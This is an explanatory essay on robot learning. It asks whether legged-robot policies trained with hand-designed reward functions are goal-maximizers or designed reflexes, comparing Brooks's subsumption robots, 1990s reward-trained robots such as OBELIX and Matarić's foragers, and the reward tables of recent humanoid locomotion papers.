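# Hand-designed rewards in robot learning: are the learned policies goal-maximizers or designed reflexes?

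## Control layers, reward functions and the argument that links them

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. The machine acts, a formula scores the result, and an algorithm adjusts the machine so that its later actions score higher. Engineers use this method to make legged robots walk. Their formula is usually a sum of many weighted parts, such as points for moving at the commanded speed and deductions for jerky joint movements or a foot that slides along the floor.

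Such sums can be compared with the way Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began to control mobile robots in the mid-1980s. He used stacks of small hand-built modules that linked sensors to motors, with no central plan. If a modern scoring formula specifies behaviour in similar detail, the trained robot may be closer to Brooks's machines than its training method suggests. The dispute is over whether the trained robot is a goal-maximizer or a designed reflex. A *goal-maximizer* chooses actions according to how well each is likely to bring about some outcome. A *designed reflex* is a fixed response to sensor readings whose form a designer chose. If something blocks the usual way to an outcome, a goal-maximizer tries another way, while a reflex carries on as before.

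### Allen and its three layers

Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes the view of robot control that dominated the field when Brooks started. A control system had three parts, for sensing, planning and execution. The sensing part built a model of the world, and the planner searched that model for a way to reach the goal an operator had supplied. In such a robot, the goal is a distinct item of data that the planner reads.

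Brooks's *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986) divided the problem differently, by outward behaviour. Brooks listed eight "levels of competence", numbered from 0, and defined each as an "informal specification of a desired class of behaviors". At level 0 the robot avoids contact with objects, at level 1 it wanders without hitting things, and at level 2 it explores by heading for distant places that look reachable. Higher levels include map-making and reasoning about objects. For each level, the engineer builds and debugs a layer of modules, then leaves it unchanged and adds the next layer on top. Brooks called the scheme a subsumption architecture because an upper layer can take over (subsume) the role of a lower one.

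The first robot to run on it was Allen, a cylinder about 17 inches across and 30 inches high with a ring of twelve sonar range sensors. Its bottom layer kept it from colliding with things. One module treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and added the forces up. When the sum was large enough, a module called Runaway sent a command to turn and move away. Another module, Collide, sent a halt signal whenever something was dead ahead. Collide had no information about whether the robot was moving, but a halt signal had no effect on a stationary robot. With this layer alone, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until something came near, and two people could herd it through a doorway.

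The second layer made the robot wander. About every ten seconds, one module produced a random heading. Another module, Avoid, treated that heading as an attracting force, added the repulsive forces from the layer below, and output a heading that veered away from obstacles.

At this point two modules, Runaway below and Avoid above, sent commands to the same motors, and the wiring determined which commands reached them. The wire from Avoid ended at the input where Runaway's commands normally arrived. Any message on the upper wire replaced the message from below and blocked the lower wire for a preset time, which Brooks called *suppression*. (A second device, *inhibition*, blocked a module's output without replacing it.) When the upper layer stopped sending messages, the block expired and the lower layer's commands went through again, so the robot still dodged obstacles if a higher layer failed.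 The engineer had set the priority in advance by choosing where the wire ended, and no module compared the two commands.

Allen's third layer selected places for the robot to go. When Allen had been idle for a few seconds, a module called Whenlook blocked the wandering and started a search for a corridor of free space. Brooks intended to use stereo cameras for the search, but they were not ready, so a sonar routine was used instead. A module called Pathplan then received an angle and a distance, sent headings down to Avoid, and used motion reports from the wheels to calculate how far the robot had actually traveled. Allen detoured around people who walked in front of it and still reached the selected place. Sonar errors sometimes put that place behind a wall. Allen then stopped where the pull of the target and the push of the wall cancelled out, until Whenlook detected that it was idle and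 started a new search. To a bystander, Allen would have seemed to give up and try something else, but a timer and a vector sum produced this behavior.

No module in Allen's two lower layers holds a description of an outcome. Brooks's list of levels included staying undamaged and exploring the laboratory, but nothing in the robot records these purposes. The third layer is a partial exception, because its Pathplan module takes what the 1986 paper calls a "goal specification". But this goal is an angle and a distance, and it lapses when the robot arrives. No module records why the robot should go to distant places.

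### Where Brooks located the purpose

In 1986 Brooks listed multiple, conflicting goals among the things a robot's control system must cope with. He counted it an advantage of layers that each could work on its own goal at the same time, so that nobody had to decide early which one to pursue. But he denied that the goals needed a central record. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, wrote of his robots as a group that their seemingly goal-directed behaviour emerges from the interaction of simpler behaviours that are not goal-directed.

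Brooks's best case was Herbert, a robot that collected empty soda cans from offices. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) reports that Herbert kept no internal state for longer than three seconds and that its behaviour modules sent each other no messages. The module that found cans steered the robot until the arm faced one, and the arm modules started when the wheels stopped turning. The hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers, so a person could hand Herbert a can and it would carry the can off just as if it had found it. Brooks called this behaviour "apparently goal directed" and warned that observers easily credit such a machine with path planning and map building that it does not do.

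In the same 1991 paper, Brooks rejects explicit representations of goals within the machine, but he also says that systems like Toto, a robot that built a map out of small active modules, can have goals. A higher layer of Toto "excited" one place in the map, the excitation spread from neighbour to neighbour, and the robot followed it back to that place. If several places were excited, it headed for the nearest. The two statements are consistent if Brooks was objecting to goals as central symbols that a planner consults, and accepted a destination that exists only as a pattern of activity. He also credits Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling with the insight that an observer can legitimately speak of a machine's goals even when the machine handles no symbols for them, because the designer's account of what the signals mean can be "compiled away" before the machine runs.

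Brooks acknowledged that his laboratory had not managed to make a robot learn a new behaviour module, and that an attempt through simulated evolution had failed. He also described a harder problem, which he called synthesis, of automatically deriving a behaviour that carries out a given task. He expected no progress on it in the near future. Robots that combined layers with rewards already existed by then. The methods that now produce walking robots go further and do something close to what Brooks meant by synthesis.

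### How engineers train a robot to walk

Training produces a *policy*, a function (in practice a neural network) that turns the robot's sensor readings, and any command from an operator, into actions. *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical policy, which runs fifty times a second on a humanoid's onboard computer. It receives the robot's rotation and orientation from a motion sensor, and the position and speed of each joint from encoders. *Loco-Loco-RL* (2026) lists all 48 numbers its policy receives on another humanoid: three each for acceleration, rotation, the direction of gravity and the commanded velocity, plus 18 joint positions and 18 joint speeds. The reward score is not one of these inputs.

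The score comes from the *reward function*, the formula that rates each moment of training. It is a weighted sum, r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …, and each weighted component is called a *reward term*. *SOLO* (2026), which trains a humanoid to walk over terrain with few footholds, gives its formulas. Its term for forward and sideways speed is 3.0 × exp(−e²/0.5²), where e is the gap between the commanded velocity and the actual one. A perfect match earns 3.0 points, a gap of 0.25 metres per second earns about 2.3, and a gap of one metre per second earns almost nothing. Another term subtracts 0.25 times the square of the body's vertical speed. A vertical speed of 0.25 metres per second therefore subtracts under 0.02 points, while the same error in walking speed loses about 0.66, some forty times as much. The engineers choose the weights to set how much each kind of error matters relative to the others.

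The speed term is a *task term*, which scores the desired outcome. A *shaping term* guides learning or the manner of movement beyond that outcome. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) uses several shaping terms for the humanoid BRUCE, including terms for how long each foot stays in the air, foot slip, and step timing. The boundary between the two types is not always sharp. *CAP* (2026) assigns positive weights to task rewards and negative weights to penalties, but lists a negative weight on sideways drift under task rewards.

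Training increases the *return*, a sum of rewards over time in which later rewards count for less, rather than the immediate reward alone: G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The *discount factor* γ is 0.99 on the multi-gait humanoid. If a training step lasts as long as a step of the onboard policy, a fiftieth of a second, then a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of an immediate one and a reward five seconds away for about 8 per cent, so the return depends mainly on rewards within the next few seconds.

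All of this happens in a physics simulator, where the engineers ran 4,096 copies of the humanoid in parallel. A standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, compares the results of the robot's actions with the results predicted by a second network, the critic. It then makes the actions that did better than predicted more probable, in small steps. Because no simulator matches a real robot exactly, engineers also vary the simulated one. In *Loco-Loco-RL* joint properties vary by up to 50 per cent either way from their starting values, and in *CAP* the robot is shoved every 16 seconds. The finished policy then runs on the real robot, in the multi-gait case with no further training.

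Engineers also control training through curricula and termination rules, neither of which appears in the reward sum. A *curriculum* is a schedule that changes the difficulty of training, or the weights of the reward terms, as learning proceeds. For the multi-gait humanoid, it lengthens the minimum delay between a command and the motor's response from two time steps to five. A *termination rule* ends a training episode when some condition holds. In *Booster Gym* (2025), a training framework for humanoids, an episode ends if the robot's body drops too low or moves too fast, and the robot receives no further reward. This loss can be a heavy penalty, since with a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that earns a steady one point per step loses about 100 points of return by falling. Engineers can also penalize the fall directly. *From Language to Locomotion* (2025), which trains a humanoid to copy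 recorded motions, sets a weight of −200 on termination. It also applies a curriculum to the termination rule. Early in training, an episode ends only when the robot strays more than 1.5 metres from the recorded motion, and this tolerance then shrinks.

The reward function, the curriculum and the termination rule shape the network's weights during training in the simulator. Only the trained network is then copied to the robot.

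### The argument in premises

A walking robot of this kind and Allen have something in common, then. In both, engineers wrote down in some detail what they wanted to see, and in neither does the running machine consult what they wrote. The argument that trained robots run on designed reflexes starts from that likeness:

1. Engineers write reward terms that describe how the robot should behave.
2. The control layers of a subsumption robot also express a designer's description of how the robot should behave.
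3. Training yields a policy that does what the reward terms describe.

Conclusion: the trained policy, like a subsumption layer, is a designed reflex and not a goal-maximizer.

No single author appears to have stated the whole argument, but each part has a source. Engineers supply the first premise whenever they explain their reward terms. The BRUCE paper says that its gait terms encourage natural stepping patterns, and *From Language to Locomotion* calls its reward "meticulously designed" for both performance and realistic motion. The second premise is Brooks's definition of a level of competence. The third is mostly an assumption, implied by the engineers' choice of verbs. In the BRUCE paper, most terms "encourage" or "promote" something, but a term for standing still is meant to "ensure" that the robot holds its pose when idle. The argument needs the stronger verb, because a term that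 only encourages a behaviour may fail to produce it.

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks responds to the claim that learning does best when engineers keep their own knowledge out of it. He argues that so-called end-to-end learning still relies on people to specify what the "ends" are. The essay then discusses how engineers prepare the data that enters a learning system, for example by filtering speech signals. This supports the general idea that learned systems still depend on human design, but the essay does not say that reward terms are control layers or that trained robots lack goals.

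Control layers and reward functions are also less alike than the premises suggest. Brooks distinguished a level of competence, which is a specification, from the layer that achieves it, which is a mechanism running in the robot. A reward term corresponds to the level. The layer corresponds to the trained policy, or some part of it, which nobody wired by hand. The sums differ in a similar way. Allen added up forces as it acted, and the result moved its motors, whereas a reward function adds up points during training, and the result changes a network that will move the motors later.

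The word "behave" in the first premise can refer to how a robot moves or to what it achieves. A reward term for the timing of footsteps describes a way of moving, while a term for matching a commanded speed describes a result and doesn't specify how the legs should produce it. The argument is plausible because of terms that describe ways of moving, and a reward function made up only of terms that describe results would hardly suggest it. The premises leave open the theoretical question of how far any term can describe a goal or determine what a policy pursues.

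### Two questions inside the conclusion

The conclusion that the behaviour is a designed reflex combines two claims. The first is that a designer, rather than a learning process, fixed the behaviour. The second is that the system produces it by a fixed response rather than by a choice that depends on the likely consequences. Knowing whether one claim is true does not settle whether the other is.

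| | Fixed response | Choice by consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **A designer fixed it** | An automatic door opens whenever someone steps in front of its sensor. | A car's navigation system compares routes by predicted arrival time and picks the quickest. |
| **Learning fixed it** | A man whose electrician has moved the light switch still reaches for the old spot in the dark. | A driver who has learned a city over the years finds a bridge closed and works out the best way round. |

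The navigation system is a problem for the argument. Engineers wrote every line of it, including the quantity it minimizes, and it still selects routes by where they lead. So proof that designers had specified a robot's behaviour in full detail would not, without a further premise, show that the robot acts on reflex. The opposite inference also fails, because a process that rewards results can produce a policy that doesn't take results into account. The man at the light switch acquired his habit because reaching there used to turn on the light, and now he reaches there regardless.

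The first question is also a matter of degree. The designer of a walking robot may set the speed and rhythm of its steps and let training determine how each joint moves.

The columns of the table differ in whether comparing likely outcomes helps select the action. This depends on what happens between input and output, so the second question can't be settled by definition. Being a function from inputs to actions doesn't make a policy a reflex, because a navigation system is also a function from inputs (a map, a position, a destination) to an output. Nor does describing a policy as maximizing something make it a goal-maximizer, because any device can be described that way. The automatic door, for example, can be said to maximize the number of times it opens for people.

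Different parts of a robot can belong in different cells, as Allen's do. Its halt signal worked like an automatic door in reverse, with an obstacle stopping motion instead of triggering it. Its third layer was much closer to the navigation system because it picked a distant spot, measured its progress and corrected its heading when people got in the way, though it never compared routes.

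## Early robots whose layers were trained by reward

Allen's builders wired every layer by hand, and in 1991 Brooks still listed learning a new layer among his laboratory's failures. Other researchers were already trying to add learning by keeping the robot divided into modules and using rewards to train either the inside of each module or the choice between modules. Layers and rewards can be compared directly in these robots, because each robot contains both and an observer can check what each contributed.

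### OBELIX

OBELIX was a round, wheeled robot, a foot across, that pushed empty cartons around a laboratory at IBM. Mahadevan and Connell, who described it in 1991, trained it because programming the modules of a layered robot was laborious and required a deep understanding of how the robot and its surroundings interact. They also thought it was often much easier to write a reward function for a task than a program that carries it out.

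The robot's sensors supplied only 18 bits of information. Sixteen came from eight sonar units, four facing forward and two on each side. Each unit had one bit for an object between 9 and 18 inches away and another for an object between 18 and 30. A "bump" bit came on when something was right against the front of the robot, and a "stuck" bit came on when the drive motor drew too much current. Together, the 18 bits allow about 262,000 different readings. For each reading, the robot could go forward or turn on the spot to the left or right by 22 or 45 degrees, which gave it five actions.

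Mahadevan and Connell split the task into finding a box, pushing it and getting free when stuck. They gave each part its own module and each module its own reward:

| Module | Gains | Losses | When active | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finder | +3 when a forward move turns on the near bits of the central front sonars | −1 when those bits stay off | Always | Lowest |
| Pusher | +1 for going forward while still touching the box | −3 for losing contact | While pushing, and for 5 steps afterwards | Middle |
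| Unwedger | +1 for getting free and going forward again | −3 for staying stuck | While stuck, and for 5 steps afterwards | Highest |

People set the last two columns, and the robot could not change them. When two modules sent commands at once, a suppressor node like those Brooks had used passed on the higher-priority command. The five extra steps corrected an earlier idea, because a pusher that switched off the moment it lost the box would never have had the chance to learn how to get it back.

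Inside each module, learning filled in the actions by a method called Q-learning. The module keeps a number Q(x, a) for every action a and every sensor reading x, an estimate of the reward that will follow from taking that action there. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + β(r + γE(y) − Q(x, a))

Here r is the reward just received, y is the new sensor reading, E(y) is the highest number stored for any action at y, γ is the discount factor, and β sets the size of the correction. An action that turns out better than its estimate gets a higher number. Nine times out of ten the robot took the action with the highest number, and otherwise it picked one at random. The robot could not encounter all of the quarter of a million possible readings, so Mahadevan and Connell tried two ways of applying each update to similar readings. One counted how many bits differed and gave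 the bump and stuck bits extra weight. The other grouped readings into statistical clusters.

In a run of 2,000 steps, Mahadevan and Connell's layered robot pushed a box for 72 steps with the clustering method and 65 with the bit-counting method. They compared this with a single module that was always active and earned 1 point for each step of pushing and nothing otherwise. It pushed for 35 and 27 steps, respectively. They also wrote a program by hand for each module. The learned modules mostly came close to these programs or beat them, but the hand-written finder did better than the learned one, which ended the clustering run with an average of 0.16 points per step on a scale from −1 to 3. Even random moves worked well for getting unstuck, since they soon free a robot from a wall.

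Even 72 steps is less than 4 per cent of the run. Mahadevan and Connell blamed the low numbers partly on the difficulty of detecting boxes with sonar. They called the task quite simple, said that the bit-counting method would scale badly and that the clustering method needed careful tuning, and acknowledged that other modular designs might do as well as subsumption. It is also hard to credit the doubling to the layers themselves, because the layered robot also had more frequent rewards than the single learner and human instructions about when to switch between modules. Mahadevan and Connell did not try a single learner with the three rewards added together, which would have been closest to what engineers do now.

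The finder's reward gives points for approaching anything that turns on the near bits, whether it is a box or a wall. Mahadevan and Connell knew this and used the bits as a rough filter, leaving the unwedger to deal with the walls. The designers' goal of finding boxes therefore depended on the reward, the unwedger and the order of priority together, and was not specified in any one of them.

OBELIX's designers called its trained modules reactive because each action depended only on current sensor readings. Each module chose actions by comparing estimates of future reward, which resembles choosing by consequences. But the estimates summarized past trials, and the robot could not work out the result of an action it had not tried. If someone had crossed the wires so that "left" turned the robot right, the module would have kept choosing "left" until enough bad results had lowered the estimate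 for that action. This makes its behavior closer to habit than to planning. A modern walking policy lacks even the stored estimates, because they belong to the critic, which is used only during training in simulation.

### Matarić's foraging robots

OBELIX learned its modules, but their priorities were fixed. A year before, Pattie Maes and Brooks had tried the reverse, giving a robot ready-made behaviours and having it learn to coordinate them. In *Interaction and Intelligent Behavior*, a doctoral thesis that Brooks supervised at MIT, Matarić (1994) took the same approach as Maes and Brooks with up to four robots, which had to find pucks, pick them up with a gripper and carry them to a home area.

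Matarić hand-built four behaviours for the robots, which could wander, spread out, go home or rest. She also built in reflexes for grasping pucks, dropping them and avoiding obstacles, partly because a robot that had to learn collision avoidance by trial and error might damage itself before it learned. The robots had to learn only which behaviour suited which situation. Four yes-or-no facts defined the situation: whether the robot had a puck, whether it was at home, whether another robot was near, and whether its internal clock indicated night. The robot had to rank the four behaviours in each of the 16 possible situations, so it had to fill in a table of 64 numbers.

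Some rewards came from events. A robot gained points for grasping a puck, for dropping one at home and for being at home when night ended, and it lost points for dropping a puck or waking up anywhere else. Other rewards came from what Matarić called progress estimators, which scored a behaviour while it was still going on. The first applied only when another robot was near, and gave points for moving away from it. The second applied only when the robot was carrying a puck, and gave points for moving closer to home and subtracted points for moving away. Matarić added the estimators because a robot carrying a puck might dodge an obstacle and happen to end up at home. If only arrival were rewarded, dodging would get the credit. Giving points throughout the approach to home reduces the effect of such accidents on what the robot learns.

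The total was a weighted sum:

R = uR_E + vR_I + wR_H, with u + v + w = 1

R_E covers the events, R_I the distance from other robots and R_H the distance from home. Apart from its size, the formula is like those engineers now use to train walking robots. Matarić tried different weights, but they made learning neither faster nor more stable. She was not surprised, because the task's subgoals were independent of one another.

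To test the rewards, Matarić worked out the best table by hand from earlier foraging experiments and checked it against alternatives. She then ran 60 trials of 15 minutes, 20 for each of three reward schemes, and measured how much of that table the robots learned. Robots rewarded only for delivering a puck home learned at most a third of it. Those given all the event rewards learned at least half, and those also given the progress estimators learned at least two thirds. The comparison between the first two schemes doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because the robots with the single reward also used a different algorithm, Q-learning, while the others added up the points that each behaviour had earned in each condition. Only the reward changed between the second and third schemes.

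One learned table, which Matarić prints in full, has the same top choice as the hand-made table in 15 of the 16 conditions. In the exception, the robot is carrying a puck by day, away from home, with another robot close by. The hand-made table sends it home. The learned table gives wandering a value of 100 and going home 95, since both move the robot away from its neighbour, which earns points. Rare conditions, such as carrying a puck past another robot just as night fell, were also hard to learn.

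The argument's third premise is that training yields what the reward terms describe. Matarić's experiment is about as favourable a setting for that premise as there could be, because it scored robots by their agreement with a designer's table. Even so, the result depended on which reward terms she wrote. The reward for delivering pucks accurately described the purpose of the task, but robots trained with it learned at most a third of the table. To get most of the rest, she had to add terms that each supplied part of the solution.

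Matarić wrote in her thesis that a reward function "implicitly encodes domain knowledge" and so biases what the robot can learn. In *Learning in Multi-Robot Systems* (Matarić, 1996), she wrote more bluntly that reinforcement learning methods "hide it in the reinforcement function" instead of making such knowledge explicit. This is an early version of the argument's first premise, but Matarić, a student of Brooks, did not conclude that trained robots have no goals. She thought that robots in a noisy world needed their designer's knowledge, and recommended putting it into the reward deliberately.

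### Robot shaping

In Italy and Belgium, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti took the word "shaping" from the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who trained animals by rewarding successive approximations to the behaviour he wanted. In their paper *Robot shaping* (1994), the purpose is to get a robot to perform "a predefined target behavior". In their experiments, a separate program, called the reinforcement program, monitored the robot and gave it rewards and punishments at nearly every step.

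The robot learned a set of condition-action rules. Shalizi's *Crawling Towards the Light*, a 1999 review of Dorigo and Colombetti's book, explains that each rule proposes an action when a particular message appears, usually from a sensor. If several rules fire, the strongest usually wins. Rewards strengthen the rule that acted, and part of the gain passes back to the rules that set it up. A genetic algorithm breeds new rules from the strong ones. Such a rule is very close to the definition of a reflex, except that it is learned rather than written by a designer. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) acknowledged that their own earlier robots, which chose every action from current stimuli, could produce what they called pseudosequences but not proper sequences, in which the next action also depends on some internal state.

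To make a robot chase lights but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise, Dorigo and Colombetti would train one set of rules to chase and another to hide, each with its own rewards, then freeze both and train a coordinator to choose between them. Shalizi reports that this was much easier than training the whole pattern at once, because the chasing rules could ignore noise and the hiding rules could ignore light. The hard part was designing the coordinator's reward, because a reward that is sensible for each local choice does not guarantee correct behavior overall. The coordinator thus learned from reward the kind of priority order that Mahadevan and Connell had set by hand.

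The rewards left much of the robot's method unspecified. Dorigo (1995), in *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, reports that a small robot learned to approach a light under several kinds of noise and damage. A hand-wired controller would have needed rewiring for some of these cases. Researchers also already distinguished explicitly between rewarding an outcome and rewarding steps towards it. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) combined delayed rewards for reaching a particular state with immediate rewards from a trainer who judged whether each action helped to prepare for the goal. These correspond roughly to task terms and shaping terms.

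This group came closest to the idea that a reward function is a design for behaviour. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a late-1990s paper by Urzelai, Floreano, Dorigo and Colombetti, calls the reinforcement program a "high-level specification of the desired behavior", which learning "translates" into a working controller. The *robot shaping* page of Edinburgh's Mobile Robotics Research Group uses a programming metaphor in which the designer states the task in a high-level language and the learning algorithm compiles it.

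If learning really worked like a compiler, the third premise would hold, because a correct compiler produces a program that does what its source code specifies. But Urzelai and colleagues add that the translation is sensitive to unmodelled features of the robot and its surroundings that the designer may not know about. They therefore insist on testing the finished robot for two faults. It may have failed to learn what its trainers taught, or it may have correctly learned something they were wrong to teach.

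In their own experiment, robot controllers evolved to recharge the battery when it ran low, although the selection score did not measure battery charge. The robot was a Khepera, 55 millimetres across, with modules for driving straight, avoiding obstacles, following a light and recharging. Rewards trained only the obstacle module, which gained a point when its proximity readings fell and lost one when they rose. At every moment the module with the highest activation level controlled the motors. A genetic algorithm set the connections that determined those levels, so engineers supplied the ability to recharge and selection determined when the robot used it. The algorithm bred 100 controllers over 40 generations, which took about two days, and selected the ones that drove fast and straight while keeping away from walls. A robot with an empty battery stopped earning points, and without recharging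 it could reach only about 0.5 out of 1. After 25 generations the best controllers scored above 0.7 and went to the charger when they ran low.

### Layers and reward terms part by part

Reward terms are used only to train the layers that control the robot's movement. If OBELIX's three reward formulas had been deleted at the end of its run, the robot would have stopped improving but would still have pushed boxes just as well.

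This distinction is less clear for some robots of the 1990s, because they kept learning while they worked. Matarić's progress estimators gave reward, but they also stopped any behaviour that was making no progress, which is a control layer's job. Urzelai and colleagues gave their Khepera a gripper and a module that learned to tell small objects from walls, with reward from a sensor in the gripper. When they replaced objects 10 millimetres wide with ones 25 millimetres wide, the module made mistakes for a while and then relearned the difference on its own. In both cases the finished robot still used the reward. The walking policies described earlier run on the real robot without it, so the distinction fully applies to them.

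Layers and reward terms also resolve conflicts differently. When OBELIX was stuck, the unwedger's command replaced the pusher's, however many points the pusher could have gained. In a summed reward, a gain in one term can offset a loss in another. This happened within the pusher's own reward, where three steps of contact at +1 each offset one loss of contact at −3 (ignoring the discount). Engineers can imitate a priority by making one weight very large, such as the −200 for termination on the humanoid that copies recorded motions, but a large enough gain in other terms would still outweigh it. The difference is smaller when terms seldom conflict, which is how Matarić explained why her choice of weights had so little effect.

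Layers can also be removed from a layered robot after training. If someone unplugged the pusher from a trained OBELIX, the finder would still approach objects and the unwedger would still free the robot from walls. Layers can be added too, but they may need further training to work with the old ones. When Urzelai and colleagues added modules for gripping and releasing objects, they protected the existing connections from change, but the first new controllers still pushed objects against the walls because the old and new modules did not yet work together. It took about 15 more generations before the best controllers collected objects properly. In contrast, deleting a reward term after training leaves the network unchanged. Getting a policy without the term's influence requires training again, and because every term in the sum has acted on the same network, the new policy may differ in ways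 that have no obvious connection to the deleted term.

OBELIX had one reward for each layer because Mahadevan and Connell had divided the robot into modules before training began. The pusher's reward trained only the pusher. In a modern policy, training adjusts a single network using the sum of all the reward terms and sets aside no part of the network for any one of them, so adding a term does not create a module for it.

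The analogy between reward terms and layers holds only for the designer's work. Brooks, Mahadevan and Connell, and Matarić all broke a task into named pieces, decided what counted as success in each and wrote the pieces down separately. Reward terms can also have switching conditions, as layers do. Matarić's homing term, for example, counted only when the robot had a puck. A list of reward terms can therefore specify wanted behaviour in as much detail as a list of Brooks's levels of competence.

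This early work is weaker evidence about the robot that results from training. Much of what was predictable about OBELIX and Matarić's foraging robots came from parts that their designers fixed directly instead of shaping through rewards. OBELIX's designers fixed the activation conditions and priority order of its behaviours, and Matarić fixed the behaviours themselves. A walking robot with a single trained network has no such fixed parts above the level of its joints. If its designers determine its behaviour just as closely, they must do so through the reward terms, the curriculum and the termination rules.

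## What published reward functions contain

Papers on walking robots usually print the reward function as a table, with a formula and a weight for each term. These tables let us check the argument's first premise, that engineers write reward terms describing how a robot should behave. The terms can be sorted into those that specify a result and those that specify a way of moving.

Most reward terms fall into four classes. An outcome term scores what the robot achieves, such as walking at the commanded speed or staying on its feet. A posture term scores how the robot holds its body and how steadily it does so. A step term scores when, where or how hard the feet land. A protection term helps protect the hardware, for example by penalizing high motor torque or abrupt changes in joint commands. Some engineers also score how closely the robot's motion resembles recorded human motion, which belongs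 in a fifth class.

*Shape Your Body* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) uses 23 reward terms to train a single network to control walking in up to 50 simulated robots with two, four or six legs. *SSR* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 terms to train a humanoid that climbs stairs and crosses gaps using a depth camera. *AnyBody* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) first uses 18 terms to train a humanoid to copy recorded human motion. It then uses fewer terms to train the humanoid on each of several separate tasks, including walking and writing words in the air with its right wrist.

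| Reward function | Terms | Outcome | Posture | Steps | Protection | Recorded motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bohlinger and Peters, walking | 23 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Yu and colleagues, walking over obstacles | 22 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Li and colleagues, copying motion | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 13 |
| Li and colleagues, walking | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Li and colleagues, writing in the air | 8 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

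Only 6 of the 45 terms in the two long walking lists score an outcome. Another 22 describe posture or steps, 16 protect the hardware, and one compares the robot with recorded people. Some terms could fit more than one category. A penalty on hard landings, counted here under steps, also protects the joints. In Yu and colleagues' list, a second network predicts where the foot will land, and one step term measures how much of a sole-sized patch of ground there would fail to support it. One could call a well-supported foot a small outcome.

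Reclassifying a few terms would not change the overall breakdown much, and engineers group their terms in a similar way. *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides the reward for the robot Duke Humanoid V2 into task tracking, posture and balance, gait shaping, and regularization. The gait-shaping terms cover leg-swing timing, foot clearance, slip and impact. The regularization terms cover action smoothness, joint limits, self-collision and energy.

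The first premise therefore holds for the two long lists of walking rewards, where about half the terms describe a manner of moving. The protection terms support it less well, because a torque penalty rules out wasteful gaits but doesn't specify which of the remaining gaits the robot should use.

In Li and colleagues' first stage, 13 reward terms compare the position, orientation or speed of the robot's body parts with a recording. The manner of moving is the outcome they want, so these terms reward both. Their later reward for walking has nine terms, none of them about steps. Before that stage, they trained part of the network to turn a compact code into joint commands by imitating a controller that had learned from about 140 hours of human motion. They then froze that part, and the walking task trains only a small correction to the code. The style of the walk comes from the recordings,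 so most of what people specified is not in the walking reward.

Rewards for arm tasks specify less about posture. To teach the humanoid to reach past obstacles, Li and colleagues add points for bringing the wrist close to a target and subtract them for entering an obstacle. The trained robot leans, bends or squats as the obstacle requires, although no term rewards any of these movements. Li and colleagues suggest that training mostly combined movements the frozen network could already produce.

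Rewards in *Space Robotics Bench* (Orsula, Geist and colleagues, 2025), a simulator for space robots, commonly follow a sequence of subgoals. A robot arm may earn points for approaching an object, turning its gripper the right way, handling the object and reaching a stable final state. Each subgoal is a result, but their order is the engineer's plan for the task, so the rewards supply part of the solution, much as Matarić's progress estimators did for her foraging robots. Orsula and colleagues acknowledge that handcrafted rewards may bias a robot towards "preconceived solutions" and keep it from finding more efficient ones.

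### Scoring a robot with the 23 terms

A count treats all terms alike, while a reward function weights them. Bohlinger and Peters combine their terms, T₁ to T₂₃, in two steps:

r̃ = w₁T₁ + w₂T₂ + c(w₃T₃ + w₅T₅ + w₆T₆ + … + w₂₃T₂₃)

r = max(r̃, 0) + c·w₄T₄

T₁ scores forward and sideways speed, and T₂ scores turning speed. T₃ and T₄ each add a constant 0.05 points for as long as the episode continues. The other 19 terms are penalties. The curriculum coefficient c starts at 0 and rises to 1 as the robot's performance improves. Bohlinger and Peters multiply every weight by the time step, 0.02 seconds. The figures below omit this factor because it affects all terms equally.

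The speed term is 2.0 × exp(−e²/0.25), where e is the gap between the commanded and the actual velocity in metres per second. A robot moving at exactly the commanded velocity earns 2.0 points. One that is off by 0.5 metres per second earns 0.74, because e² is 0.25 and the exponential falls to 0.37. Each earns another 1.0 point for turning as commanded. At c = 0 no other terms count, so the two robots score 3.0 and 1.74, and either could lurch, drag its feet and strike its joint limits without losing a point.

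Suppose the robot that matches the target speed moves roughly and would incur 1.5 points of penalties at full weight, while the robot that misses the target speed moves neatly and would incur 0.1.

| Curriculum coefficient c | On speed, rough | Off by 0.5 m/s, neat |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.74 |
| 0.5 | 2.30 | 1.74 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.74 |

The order reverses at a coefficient of about 0.9. The reward terms stay the same throughout training, but the behaviour that scores best changes, so a reader needs the curriculum as well as the table of terms and weights.

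A robot can incur a penalty of 1.5 points without moving wildly. One term multiplies the mean squared deviation from the default joint angles by 20, so a typical deviation of 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees) in the joints it covers subtracts 1.25 points. That is almost exactly the penalty for missing the target speed by 0.5 metres per second. A tilt of 0.1 radians subtracts only 0.1 points, and a torso 5 centimetres too low subtracts about 0.08.

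The weights alone are a poor guide to each term's importance because the terms have different units. The largest weight, 40, applies to joints that pass their position limits, and it subtracts nothing if the joints stay within them. The smallest, five millionths, applies to the square of joint acceleration, so an acceleration of 100 radians per second squared subtracts 0.05 points, as much as T₃ adds.

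The expression max(r̃, 0) keeps the score from going below zero, so once the penalties cancel the points for speed and turning, further faults don't lower it. This also prevents a robot from getting a higher total score by falling early, which could happen if continuing to walk badly brought negative scores.

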